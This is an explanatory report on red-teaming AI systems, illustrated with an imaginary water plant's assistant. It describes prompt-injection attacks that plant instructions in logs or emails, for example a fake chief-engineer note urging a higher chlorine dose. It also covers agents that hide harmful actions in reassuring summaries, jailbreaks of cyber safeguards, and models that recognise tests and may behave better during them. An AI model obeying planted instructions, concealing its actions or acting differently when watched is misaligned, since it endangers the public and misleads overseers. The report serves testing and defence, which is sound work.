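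The written briefing affects what the team finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some gave testers or attacking models a single line of instruction, and others gave more than 500 words. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

To measure the effect, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and wrote nine versions of each, combining three kinds of harm with three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks per version against each of five target models, or 22,500 attacks. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

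Instructions that included examples led to more successful attacks, and those that defined the harm led to fewer. The evidence for these two effects is weaker, because the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently to a briefing. Even so, if the briefing mentions only chlorine, a report with no findings about ignored alarms is not evidence that the assistant handles alarms well.

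Testers usually begin with simple attacks. They might add a log entry with an instruction to describe low chlorine readings as genuine. If the assistant quotes the entry but warns the operator about it, the testers could reword the instruction as a note from the chief engineer, spread it over three entries, or write it in the style of a maintenance record. They could then combine it with a faked reading, if the threat model allows that.

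Red-teamers need to log every attempt, including the failures, so that readers can tell whether ten successes came from 12 attempts or 12,000. Each record should contain the model's version and settings, the planted text, the assistant's searches, the reply and the state of the plant. OpenAI also asks its red-teamers to rate the risk of each finding and explain the rating.

If testers multiply an attack's harm by its ease to get a severity score, a dangerous attack and a trivial one can score the same. Suppose they rate both harm and ease from 1 to 5. An attack that could poison the town but takes rare skill scores 5 × 1 = 5. An attack that any visitor could use to make the assistant answer in rhyme also scores 5, from 1 × 5. It is safer to report the two ratings separately and require a repair for any attack with the highest harm rating.

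The report should describe the threat model, the briefing, and both the successful and the failed attacks. It should also list what nobody tried. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex* distinguishes a report of the red-teaming results from a final report. This separation is sensible because it keeps the testers' findings on record whatever the organisation decides to do about them.

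Repairs can change the model, the software around it or the plant's procedures. The vendor might train the model to ignore instructions in log entries, while the plant's owner might restrict who can write log entries and require a second chlorine measurement before any increase in the dose. The second measurement is the most dependable of these repairs for this attack because it works even if the assistant is fooled, provided the attacker can't fake both readings.

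Finally, the testers repeat the attack several times, because the assistant's replies vary and one failed attempt proves little. If the planted entry originally worked 30 per cent of the time and the repair did nothing, there would still be a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) that five attempts in a row would fail. That chance falls below 5 per cent only with nine failures in a row. The testers should also try reworded versions of the entry and check that the assistant still reads genuine entries correctly.

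### The eight phases of the OWASP manual

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (OWASP, 2026) sets out a standard procedure that divides an exercise into eight phases. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, published it in October 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the contents of the phases when the draft came out for comment in July. The table applies the phases to the plant.

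| Phase | What the testers do | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the objectives, team and rules of engagement | Choose the question about chlorine and agree on stop conditions |
| Reconnaissance | Infer the system's design and defences from its behaviour | Ask harmless questions to learn which model and records it uses |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system | List everybody who can change the log, manuals or readings |
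| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Plant instructions in the log |
| Persistence | See whether the effect outlasts one session and opens up forbidden actions | Check whether the next shift gets the same bad advice |
| Impact assessment | Measure the consequences | Calculate the chlorine dose that would result |
| Reporting | Score the results reproducibly and explain them to different readers | Give engineers the full logs and managers the main risks |
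| Remediation | Pair each successful attack with a way to detect it, and keep it as a test | Flag log entries that address the assistant, and rerun the attack after each update |

The manual divides the attack into more phases than the sequence above, and its separate phase for persistence is particularly useful here. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. It may affect only the conversation it is used in, whereas a planted log entry stays until somebody deletes it and could mislead every shift for months.

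The last phase includes retesting, and developers add successful attacks to the automatic checks that run whenever they change the software. This is a good way to catch old flaws that return after an update, but the checks repeat known attacks, so somebody still has to look for variants.

### Attacking a copy instead of the plant

Red teams seldom attack a working water plant. An attack could endanger the people who drink the water, and even a failed one can do damage. Some older controllers stop responding when they receive an unexpected message, so a scan for devices on the network can interrupt a process. The plant can't be reset between attempts, and its operators can't treat an alarm as part of an exercise when it might be real.

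A testbed or digital twin lets the red team carry an attack through to its consequences. The testers plant an entry in a copy of the log, an operator decides what to do with the assistant's advice, and the twin calculates the resulting chlorine level. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar approach in car security, where researchers developed virtual simulators to assess the risk of collisions when somebody attacks the networks vehicles use to communicate.

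A few harmless checks on the live plant can show whether the copy is accurate. With the operators' knowledge, the testers could use a contractor's account to add a log entry that tells the assistant to end its next answer with the word "heron". If the word appears, a log entry can change what the assistant tells operators at the real plant too. If it doesn't, the testers need to find out whether the live system has a defence that the copy lacks. The check doesn't show that the assistant would also pass on dangerous advice, but the exercise on the copy tests that.

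### Who does the attacking

An organisation can use its own staff, invite outside experts, open the exercise to the public or have other AI models carry out the attacks. Many exercises combine these.

| Form | Who takes part | Usual access | Main costs | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Staff of the developer or the plant | Early versions and design documents | Salaries and delays to the release | Weaknesses that follow from the known design |
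| Outside experts | Specialists in security, science, law or a language; government institutes | Whatever the host agrees to, from an early version to the released product | Fees, staff time and protecting secrets | Harms that take special knowledge to recognise |
| Public contest | Volunteers, from amateurs to professional hackers | Usually a finished system or one built for the contest | Prizes, a platform and sorting the entries | Many different routes to the goals that earn prizes |
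| Automated attack | An attacking model, often a judging model, and the people who instruct them | Usually a programming interface that allows thousands of attempts | Computing and human review | Variations on known attacks, and failures that occur only now and then |

According to Ahmad and colleagues, in-house teams are useful early on and when legal or secrecy problems keep outsiders away. These teams know the design, which helps them find its weak points but can also lead them to look only where the developers expect trouble.

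Outsiders supply knowledge that the developer lacks. For example, scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. Outsiders also have less reason to want a good result, although they still depend on the developer for access. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red-teamers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business, which is a further conflict of interest.

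Microsoft announced a large programme of this kind, the External Red Team Alliance, in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes its two parts. The company has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research on AI safety and security, and it is building a network of specialists who can join its red team when an exercise requires a particular language, region or technical field. Microsoft says it is doing this because no single internal team has all the expertise needed for the most serious risks.

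The group at NYU received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), as did the group at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026). The gifts come without conditions, so the researchers don't have to test Microsoft's products or deliver anything. That protects their independence, but it also means that the number of laboratories doesn't show how much red-teaming takes place. The second part matters more for the amount of red-teaming, because its specialists take part in actual exercises.

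Government institutes also provide outside expertise. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes working with the US centre on better methods for adversarial tests, including shared datasets and procedures.

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it was the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. A public contest brings in more people and more styles of attack than any company could employ. It suits a general chatbot better than the plant's assistant, because the owner can't publish the plant's network plans and maintenance records. The organisers could use a fictional plant, but the results would cover the assistant's general behaviour rather than this plant's weak points.

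Automated attacks cost much less per attempt than manual ones. Feffer and colleagues chose an attacking model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the AI Security Institute's runs on its Zero Energy range were also cheap. People still have to write the instructions and review the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated process meant to cut the work from weeks to hours, and that process still includes human review.

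Reliable cost comparisons are hard because companies keep much of their red-teaming confidential, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes. Outside experts are expensive, so a small utility would probably do best to run known attacks automatically first, which a program could do overnight, and then pay experts to work with the plant's own process engineer for a few days.

### What happens inside organisations

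A well-designed exercise can still fail because the organisation doesn't want to hear the result. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, university researchers and a risk management expert. More than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience.

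Eleven interviewees said red-teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design means redoing finished work and missing a deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Testing also narrowed to what regulators require. The risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would use any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, reasoning that regulators go after the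 worst. If the vendor of the plant's assistant worked this way, it could remove every prohibited word without ever testing what the assistant says about chlorine.

Some flaws that testers found were not repaired. Testers of a weather-forecasting system got into its internal controls and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. They also made it produce false disaster reports, which managers at first thought might make good publicity. When the managers understood the implications, they ordered the testers to stop. One tester said that the flaw lay in the system's architecture and that the defenders had no way to repair it.

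The balance of power makes such outcomes more likely. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in that position can't easily insist on a repair that would delay a release. Interviewees also said that colleagues who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output got little or no psychological support.

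The study is good evidence that these pressures exist, but with 17 interviewees, some recruited through earlier ones, it can't show how common they are. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation in particular. Ren and colleagues also left out two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work concerned faulty products rather than harm to users, so the study has no direct evidence about industrial plants. The shortage of time is not limited to China. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also reports that red-teaming in industry competes for time and attention within release cycles.

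Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are still cheap. A buyer can add pressure through the contract. The water plant's owner, for example, could require the vendor to hand over every serious finding, name the person responsible for each repair, and pay for a retest before the final instalment is due.

### Adopting the rules of cyber red teams

Security teams that attack ordinary computer networks have dealt with many of these problems for decades. Sinha and colleagues propose that AI red teams adopt their rules and that the two kinds of team merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported planning before an exercise, scanning the surrounding system, or attacking its ordinary software. The papers may exaggerate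 the divide, since teams don't publish everything and companies keep much of their work secret, but they suggest that the two groups have been testing different parts of the same systems.

The proposal has three main parts. AI red teams should write down a specific threat model based on what real attackers do, agree on rules of engagement with duties on both sides, and develop shared, well-maintained tools to replace the research code many of them use now.

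The duties answer some of the complaints in Ren's interviews. The host must define the scope and expected results, give legal protection to testers who act in good faith, let them publish after a grace period, and work with them on repairs. The testers must stay within the agreed limits and responsibly report what they find. A manager who halts an exercise because it is succeeding would be breaking an agreement, but the agreement only helps if someone is willing to enforce it.

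Sinha and colleagues discuss the objection that AI differs so much from ordinary software that the old rules would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether or not it is AI. The reply is convincing for the water plant, where an intruder might break into a server by ordinary means and plant a log entry that gets the assistant to carry out the rest of the attack. A team that tests only the model would miss the break-in, while network testers working alone might think the log entry harmless.

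Even so, AI systems create problems that the old rules don't fully cover. Many of their flaws have no known fix, whereas programmers can often remove an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade, for instance, and made little progress against them. Sinha and colleagues point out that computer security has some unfixable flaws too, such as Spectre, which affects modern processors. They recommend treating AI flaws the same way, by adding layers of protection around the weak component to make attacks harder.

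The usual timetable for disclosure also depends on flaws being repairable. A tester normally tells the developer about a flaw, waits while the developer repairs it, and then publishes. If no repair is possible, publishing mainly helps attackers, but staying silent leaves other developers unaware of the flaw. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays and coordination among more organisations. As an example of what happens without coordination, they describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

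Failures can also be hard to reproduce or explain. An ordinary flaw usually comes from an identifiable mistake, such as a wrong access setting, so a tester can point to it. A model may fail only in a rare combination of circumstances, and even its developers may not know why. The rules therefore need to specify how many times testers must repeat an attack and how often it must succeed to count as a finding.

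The cyber approach also starts from an adversary, but the assistant can cause harm without one. A tired operator might ask about the wrong pump and receive a confident answer based on the wrong manual. A tester working from the profile of a hostile group would not think to try that. A merged team would need a second set of scenarios for honest mistakes, which the plant's operators could probably write better than professional network attackers.

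## What red-team findings show and what they leave unknown

Suppose the red team at the imaginary water plant adds an entry to a copy of the maintenance log, and the assistant then advises an operator to raise the chlorine dose although the water already contains enough. The team repeats the attack ten times, and it works three times. They could tell the owner that this failure is possible, that it is easy to cause, or that it will be frequent at the plant, but each claim needs different evidence.

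The three successes prove that the failure is possible, at least for this version of the assistant with these permissions. Later tests in which the assistant behaves well can't refute that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". An existence proof doesn't require statistics, but the record must be good enough for somebody else to repeat the attack.

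Testers have to record how much effort they used so that readers can judge how easy a failure is to cause. The research organisation FAR.AI measures this effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its tests of how much an attacker would have to pay to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

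An attack that was hard to find can be easy to reuse, because the next attacker may only have to copy the text. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore scores the difficulty of finding a jailbreak separately from the skill needed to use it. It also scores how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for and how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. None of the four scores measures how often people will use the jailbreak.

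Frequency depends on the attackers as well as the system:

successful attacks a year = attempts a year × share of attempts that succeed

The exercise gives a rough estimate of how often a planted entry succeeds, 30 per cent, but no information about how often somebody will plant one. One attempt every ten years would lead to about one success every 33 years, while one attempt a week would lead to about 16 successes a year.

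A failure rate measured on hostile prompts doesn't apply to ordinary users. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that the people who ask AI models for help with hacking techniques are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. For the same reason, OpenAI's collection of prompts that had made earlier models fail was a weaker guide to behaviour after release than a random sample of conversations.

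### When two attack success rates are comparable

The attack success rate looks simple, because it is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. In practice, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, most published rates are the share of goals that attackers achieved, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

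P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works on average once in 100 tries has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Two laboratories testing the same attack on the same assistant could therefore correctly report success rates of 1 per cent and 63 per cent, if one measures success per try and the other per 100 tries.

Chouldechova's team found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods. The paper reported that its new method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, against 31 per cent for an older method. But the result for the new method came from generating 392 replies to each request and picking the most promising one, while the result for the older method came from a single reply to each request. If one reply in 100 is harmful, at least one of 392 replies will be harmful 98 per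 cent of the time.

In another check, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller version of Llama 2 160 requests with no jailbreak. They generated 50 replies to each request, using a setting that makes replies vary a lot, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

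The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one log entry in 100 always fools the water plant's assistant and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but repeating one randomly chosen entry 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of working. The owner therefore needs to know whether the testers repeated one attack or tried many different ones.

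Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each between attacking and defending models. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time, depending on the defending model. By the fifteenth, the success rate was 7.9 to 16.8 per cent. Repetition alone could account for most of that rise, because 15 independent tries, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, have about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

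In a separate experiment, attackers also did better when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies. They succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with that history and in none of 36 without it, with a limit of 15 attempts in both cases. At the water plant, a contractor who can write log entries but never sees the assistant's answers is closer to an attacker without that history, so a red team that reads every answer will overestimate what the contractor could do.

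Test prompts vary in quality as well as number. The 160 requests that Chouldechova's team reused were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited. Answering such requests is helpful, but it gives a model a bad safety score.

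The judge, usually another language model, adds errors of its own. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. The reported success rates are still 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge makes different errors on the two systems. On the first, it recognises 90 per cent of successes and counts 30 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, the figures are 76 and 16 per cent. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for every system tested.

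Some comparisons avoid most of these problems. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, gave six models the same 1,849 prompts and used the same judge for all of them. The worst model, an open-weight one that anyone can download and run, broke the rules on 44 per cent of the prompts, and the best two on under 1 per cent. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the judge alone. But the prompts were fixed single messages, so the test doesn't show how the best two would do against somebody who keeps adjusting the attack.

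A fair comparison between models is harder to arrange with an adaptive attacker, because the attacker may suit one target better than another. The security company Gray Swan tested the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with an attacking program it had trained against Anthropic's Claude models. The report advises caution in comparing the result with those of other models.

### Two public contests

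*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which members of the public tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, contestants had to use an instruction in a marketing email to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An intruder at the water plant might want the assistant to leave out an alarm in the same way.

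*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier, larger contest that also included attacks typed directly to the agent. The table compares the two contests.

| | Contest of March–April 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
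| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Main published rate | 12.7% of user sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate per attempt in both contests. The 12.7 per cent from 2025 and the 3.2 per cent from the later contest were calculated on different bases, so they don't show that agents became four times as secure. Counting only the 67,634 attempts on which participants asked for a verdict raises the later contest's rate to 12.8 per cent. The similar per-attempt rates don't show that security stayed the same either, because the models, scenarios and rules all differed.

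The 3.2 per cent is the share of attempts that succeeded for these participants, with these prizes and this information. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and were told exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They add that the rates don't represent how often attacks happen in the real world.

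The average attack success rate is not an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability, because it includes beginners' attempts and rough first drafts. Participants succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. But when the researchers reran attacks that had already worked against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so someone who already has a successful text has about a one in two chance of succeeding with it.

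The earlier contest supports the same conclusion. Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and with ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario.

The later contest's most trustworthy result is its ranking of the models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced 130 to 160 people. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, whereas attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The leading developers have since released newer models, so a buyer today would need a new ranking.

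Even a sound overall ranking can mislead a buyer who has one particular use in mind. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate of three models. But in a scenario about keeping a password secret, it failed in 30 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 failed in six and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. Gemini was the weakest overall and failed in 26 of 60 contests in a scenario about forged authority, where Opus never failed. The forged-authority scenario is more relevant to the water plant than the overall average, because the most likely attack there is a note that claims to come from the chief engineer.

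### The software around the model

The contests rank models, but a buyer gets a model inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports tests of attacks that plant something, such as a log entry, for an agent to pick up later. GPT-5.6 Sol had an overall safety score of 39.4 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 62.3 in OpenAI's own, Codex CLI. Across the models tested in Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7. Changing the harness therefore moved GPT-5.6 Sol's score by almost two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst models in Claude Code.

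The researchers also removed one element of the attack at a time, in 279 cases. The full attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time, and the version in which the planted material didn't persist succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. The plant's owner could get a similar benefit without changing the model, by letting the assistant read only log entries that a supervisor has approved.

The harness also determines what the model remembers. In one of Jain's experiments, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started afresh in every round, and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. If the red team tests the water plant's assistant in a new conversation each time, but operators keep one conversation open for a whole shift, the tested system differs from the deployed one in what it remembers.

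### What it means to find nothing

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to pay a recipient its policy didn't allow. The hardest level carried a $5,000 prize. Participants attacked that level 853 times, and none succeeded in getting the agent to pay.

By the 3/n rule, 853 independent failures put an upper bound of about 0.35 per cent on the success rate, but this bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind. The contest ran from March to August, but about 98 per cent of the attacks across all levels came in the first week, so its length is a poor measure of the effort behind it. The result also does not show that the model resisted, because a separate layer of software had to authorise payments and the agent may have agreed to some of them.

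Counting attempts can also exaggerate effort. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it invited the public to attack the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, people made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. They found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful requests, and only two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none.

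The UK's AI Security Institute then got further in much less time. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to some multi-step actions, though not to complete long tasks. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods. Still, the result shows that a few specialists can find a jailbreak within hours that another group missed in 100,000 attempts.

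More people attacked the model after its release. Within days, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software flaws that the safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates this as minor, because less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic retrained the safeguards, which now block the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also block more harmless requests. At the end of June, the company still knew of no universal jailbreak.

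SecurityWeek reported soon after the release that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have "liberated" the model. Whether that contradicts Anthropic depends on what counts as a break, so anyone who reports no findings should specify which results would have counted as findings.

Defences often do well in tests because the attackers don't adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, tailored to each defence, got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to Dziemian and colleagues, some of those defences had previously been reported to have attack success rates of zero. The study included a contest for human attackers with $20,000 in prizes, and the researchers believe that people are often the most effective attackers, especially against complex systems.

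It also helps testers to know the target's rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested customer-service agents that had to follow company policies. Standard tricks, such as emotional pleas, worked much less well than attacks that targeted edge cases in the policy. A tester who used only the standard tricks would have judged the agents safer than they were. At the water plant, the equivalent would be a log entry that cites a real exception in the plant's dosing procedure, which only someone who had read the procedure could write.

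Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks. Using three attacking models instead of the best single one uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs, at three times the cost. When one attacking model finds nothing, its own limits may therefore explain the result better than the target's robustness does.

The same caution applies to rerunning old attacks after an update. Jain's team replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again 67 per cent of the time on the original model but only 12 per cent of the time on a different model. If the vendor of the plant's assistant switches to another company's model and last year's attacks all fail, that is most likely because they were written for the old model. New attacks written for the new model could still work.

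### Models, users and organisations

Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red-teaming more broadly for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the people and organisations around them. Failures can arise from how models, users and their surroundings interact, and attacking the model alone won't expose these. They also write that most AI experts don't consider insiders as a threat, and that most testing takes place in English. They want red teams to ask, for example, how users might come to rely too much on a system.

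In a study of red-teaming contests, Dziemian and colleagues usefully tested whether a hijacked agent hides what it has done, but an AI judge rather than a real user read the agent's final reply. The result shows that agents can produce a reassuring summary after a harmful action, but not how many people would believe the summary or how many companies would notice the damage later.

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its purpose is to find rare, severe failures that an ordinary sample would miss, not to measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. For example, a year of the water plant's records might not contain a single malicious log entry, but a red team can insert one right away. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming serves this purpose, and direct their criticism at comparisons of success rates. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming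 Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise values contests for revealing what dedicated adversaries can find, particularly in models that already resist known attacks.

This is a good answer to the objection that red-teaming can't predict failure rates, but it doesn't address Majumdar and colleagues' objection, which is about where red teams look. A severe failure at a plant may require several things to go wrong together, some of them unrelated to the model. The planted entry harms the town only if the assistant gives the bad advice, an operator follows it, and nobody else checks the dose.

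Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and a list of questions, but no experiments showing that broader red-teaming finds more problems. The owner could get some evidence with fairly little effort by counting how many operators would act on the assistant's three bad answers. If several would, requiring a second person to approve any large increase would protect the town against both this attack and an ordinary mistake by the assistant.

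## When the AI system can tell that it is being tested

In the US, a new car model must pass a laboratory emissions test, in which it runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles there with software that recognised this test. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists some of the clues the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure.

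Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University reported some of the first evidence in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on Californian roads, and two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory. They called the cars A, B and C, but a later presentation by their research centre, CAFEE (2019), gives the models. According to the EPA, the limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile (about 0.043 grams a kilometre).

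| Car | In the laboratory | On five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| VW Passat | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No result given | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) |

On a longer drive, of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams a kilometre, 16 times its laboratory figure. The laboratory had tested the Jetta twice and the Passat three times, with consistent results, so more tests would only have produced the same reassuring numbers. But a car can also do worse on the road because the laboratory test leaves out some kinds of driving, as the BMW's result on the hilly route illustrates, so a gap between the two doesn't prove that software recognised the test.

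Similarly, if an AI model can recognise tests, its good results may only describe how it behaves when it recognises one. How misleading they are depends on how often the model suspects a test, both in tests and in real use, and on whether the suspicion changes what it does. Suppose it suspects a test in a share t of tests and a share d of real conversations. It misbehaves at a rate s when it suspects a test and at a rate u when it doesn't. If the situations are otherwise alike, then:

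rate in real use − rate in tests = (t − d) × (u − s)

Suppose a model suspects that it is being tested in 90 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real conversations. It misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. It will then misbehave in 1.9 per cent of tests and about 9.6 per cent of real conversations, which is about five times as often. The two rates would be the same if the model were equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion did not affect its behaviour.

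### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is the usual name for a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure the ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They measure the tendency by searching the model's reasoning and replies for unprompted remarks about testing. They need a separate experiment to find out whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test.

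Williams and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on GPT-5.2, as part of OpenAI's work on forecasting behaviour by replaying past conversations. They gathered real conversations, replayed ones and ordinary tests, including coding tasks, mathematics questions and alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or cheats. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each complete transcript as a test or as real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the oversight process.

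| Measure | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment-test samples | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about the oversight process | 62–76% of alignment-test samples | 0.12% |

A model that misbehaved only when it took a conversation to be real could therefore behave well in about 99 per cent of these tests and still misbehave in almost 95 per cent of real conversations. These figures contain no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this. The detector also read finished transcripts, which gave it an advantage over a model that has to act partway through a conversation.

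The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

In the replayed conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Even at the upper end of that range, the detector would have classified only 14 per cent of replays as tests. These results strongly support replay, although the experiment was an easy case because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations rather than an older model's.

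The model that wrote the earlier replies can affect how much a session looks like real use. This was found in *EvalDetectBench* by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who work at LASR Labs, a research programme on AI safety, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one experiment, six models each judged real coding sessions written by all six. Every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, though it should have accounted for none because all the sessions were real. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

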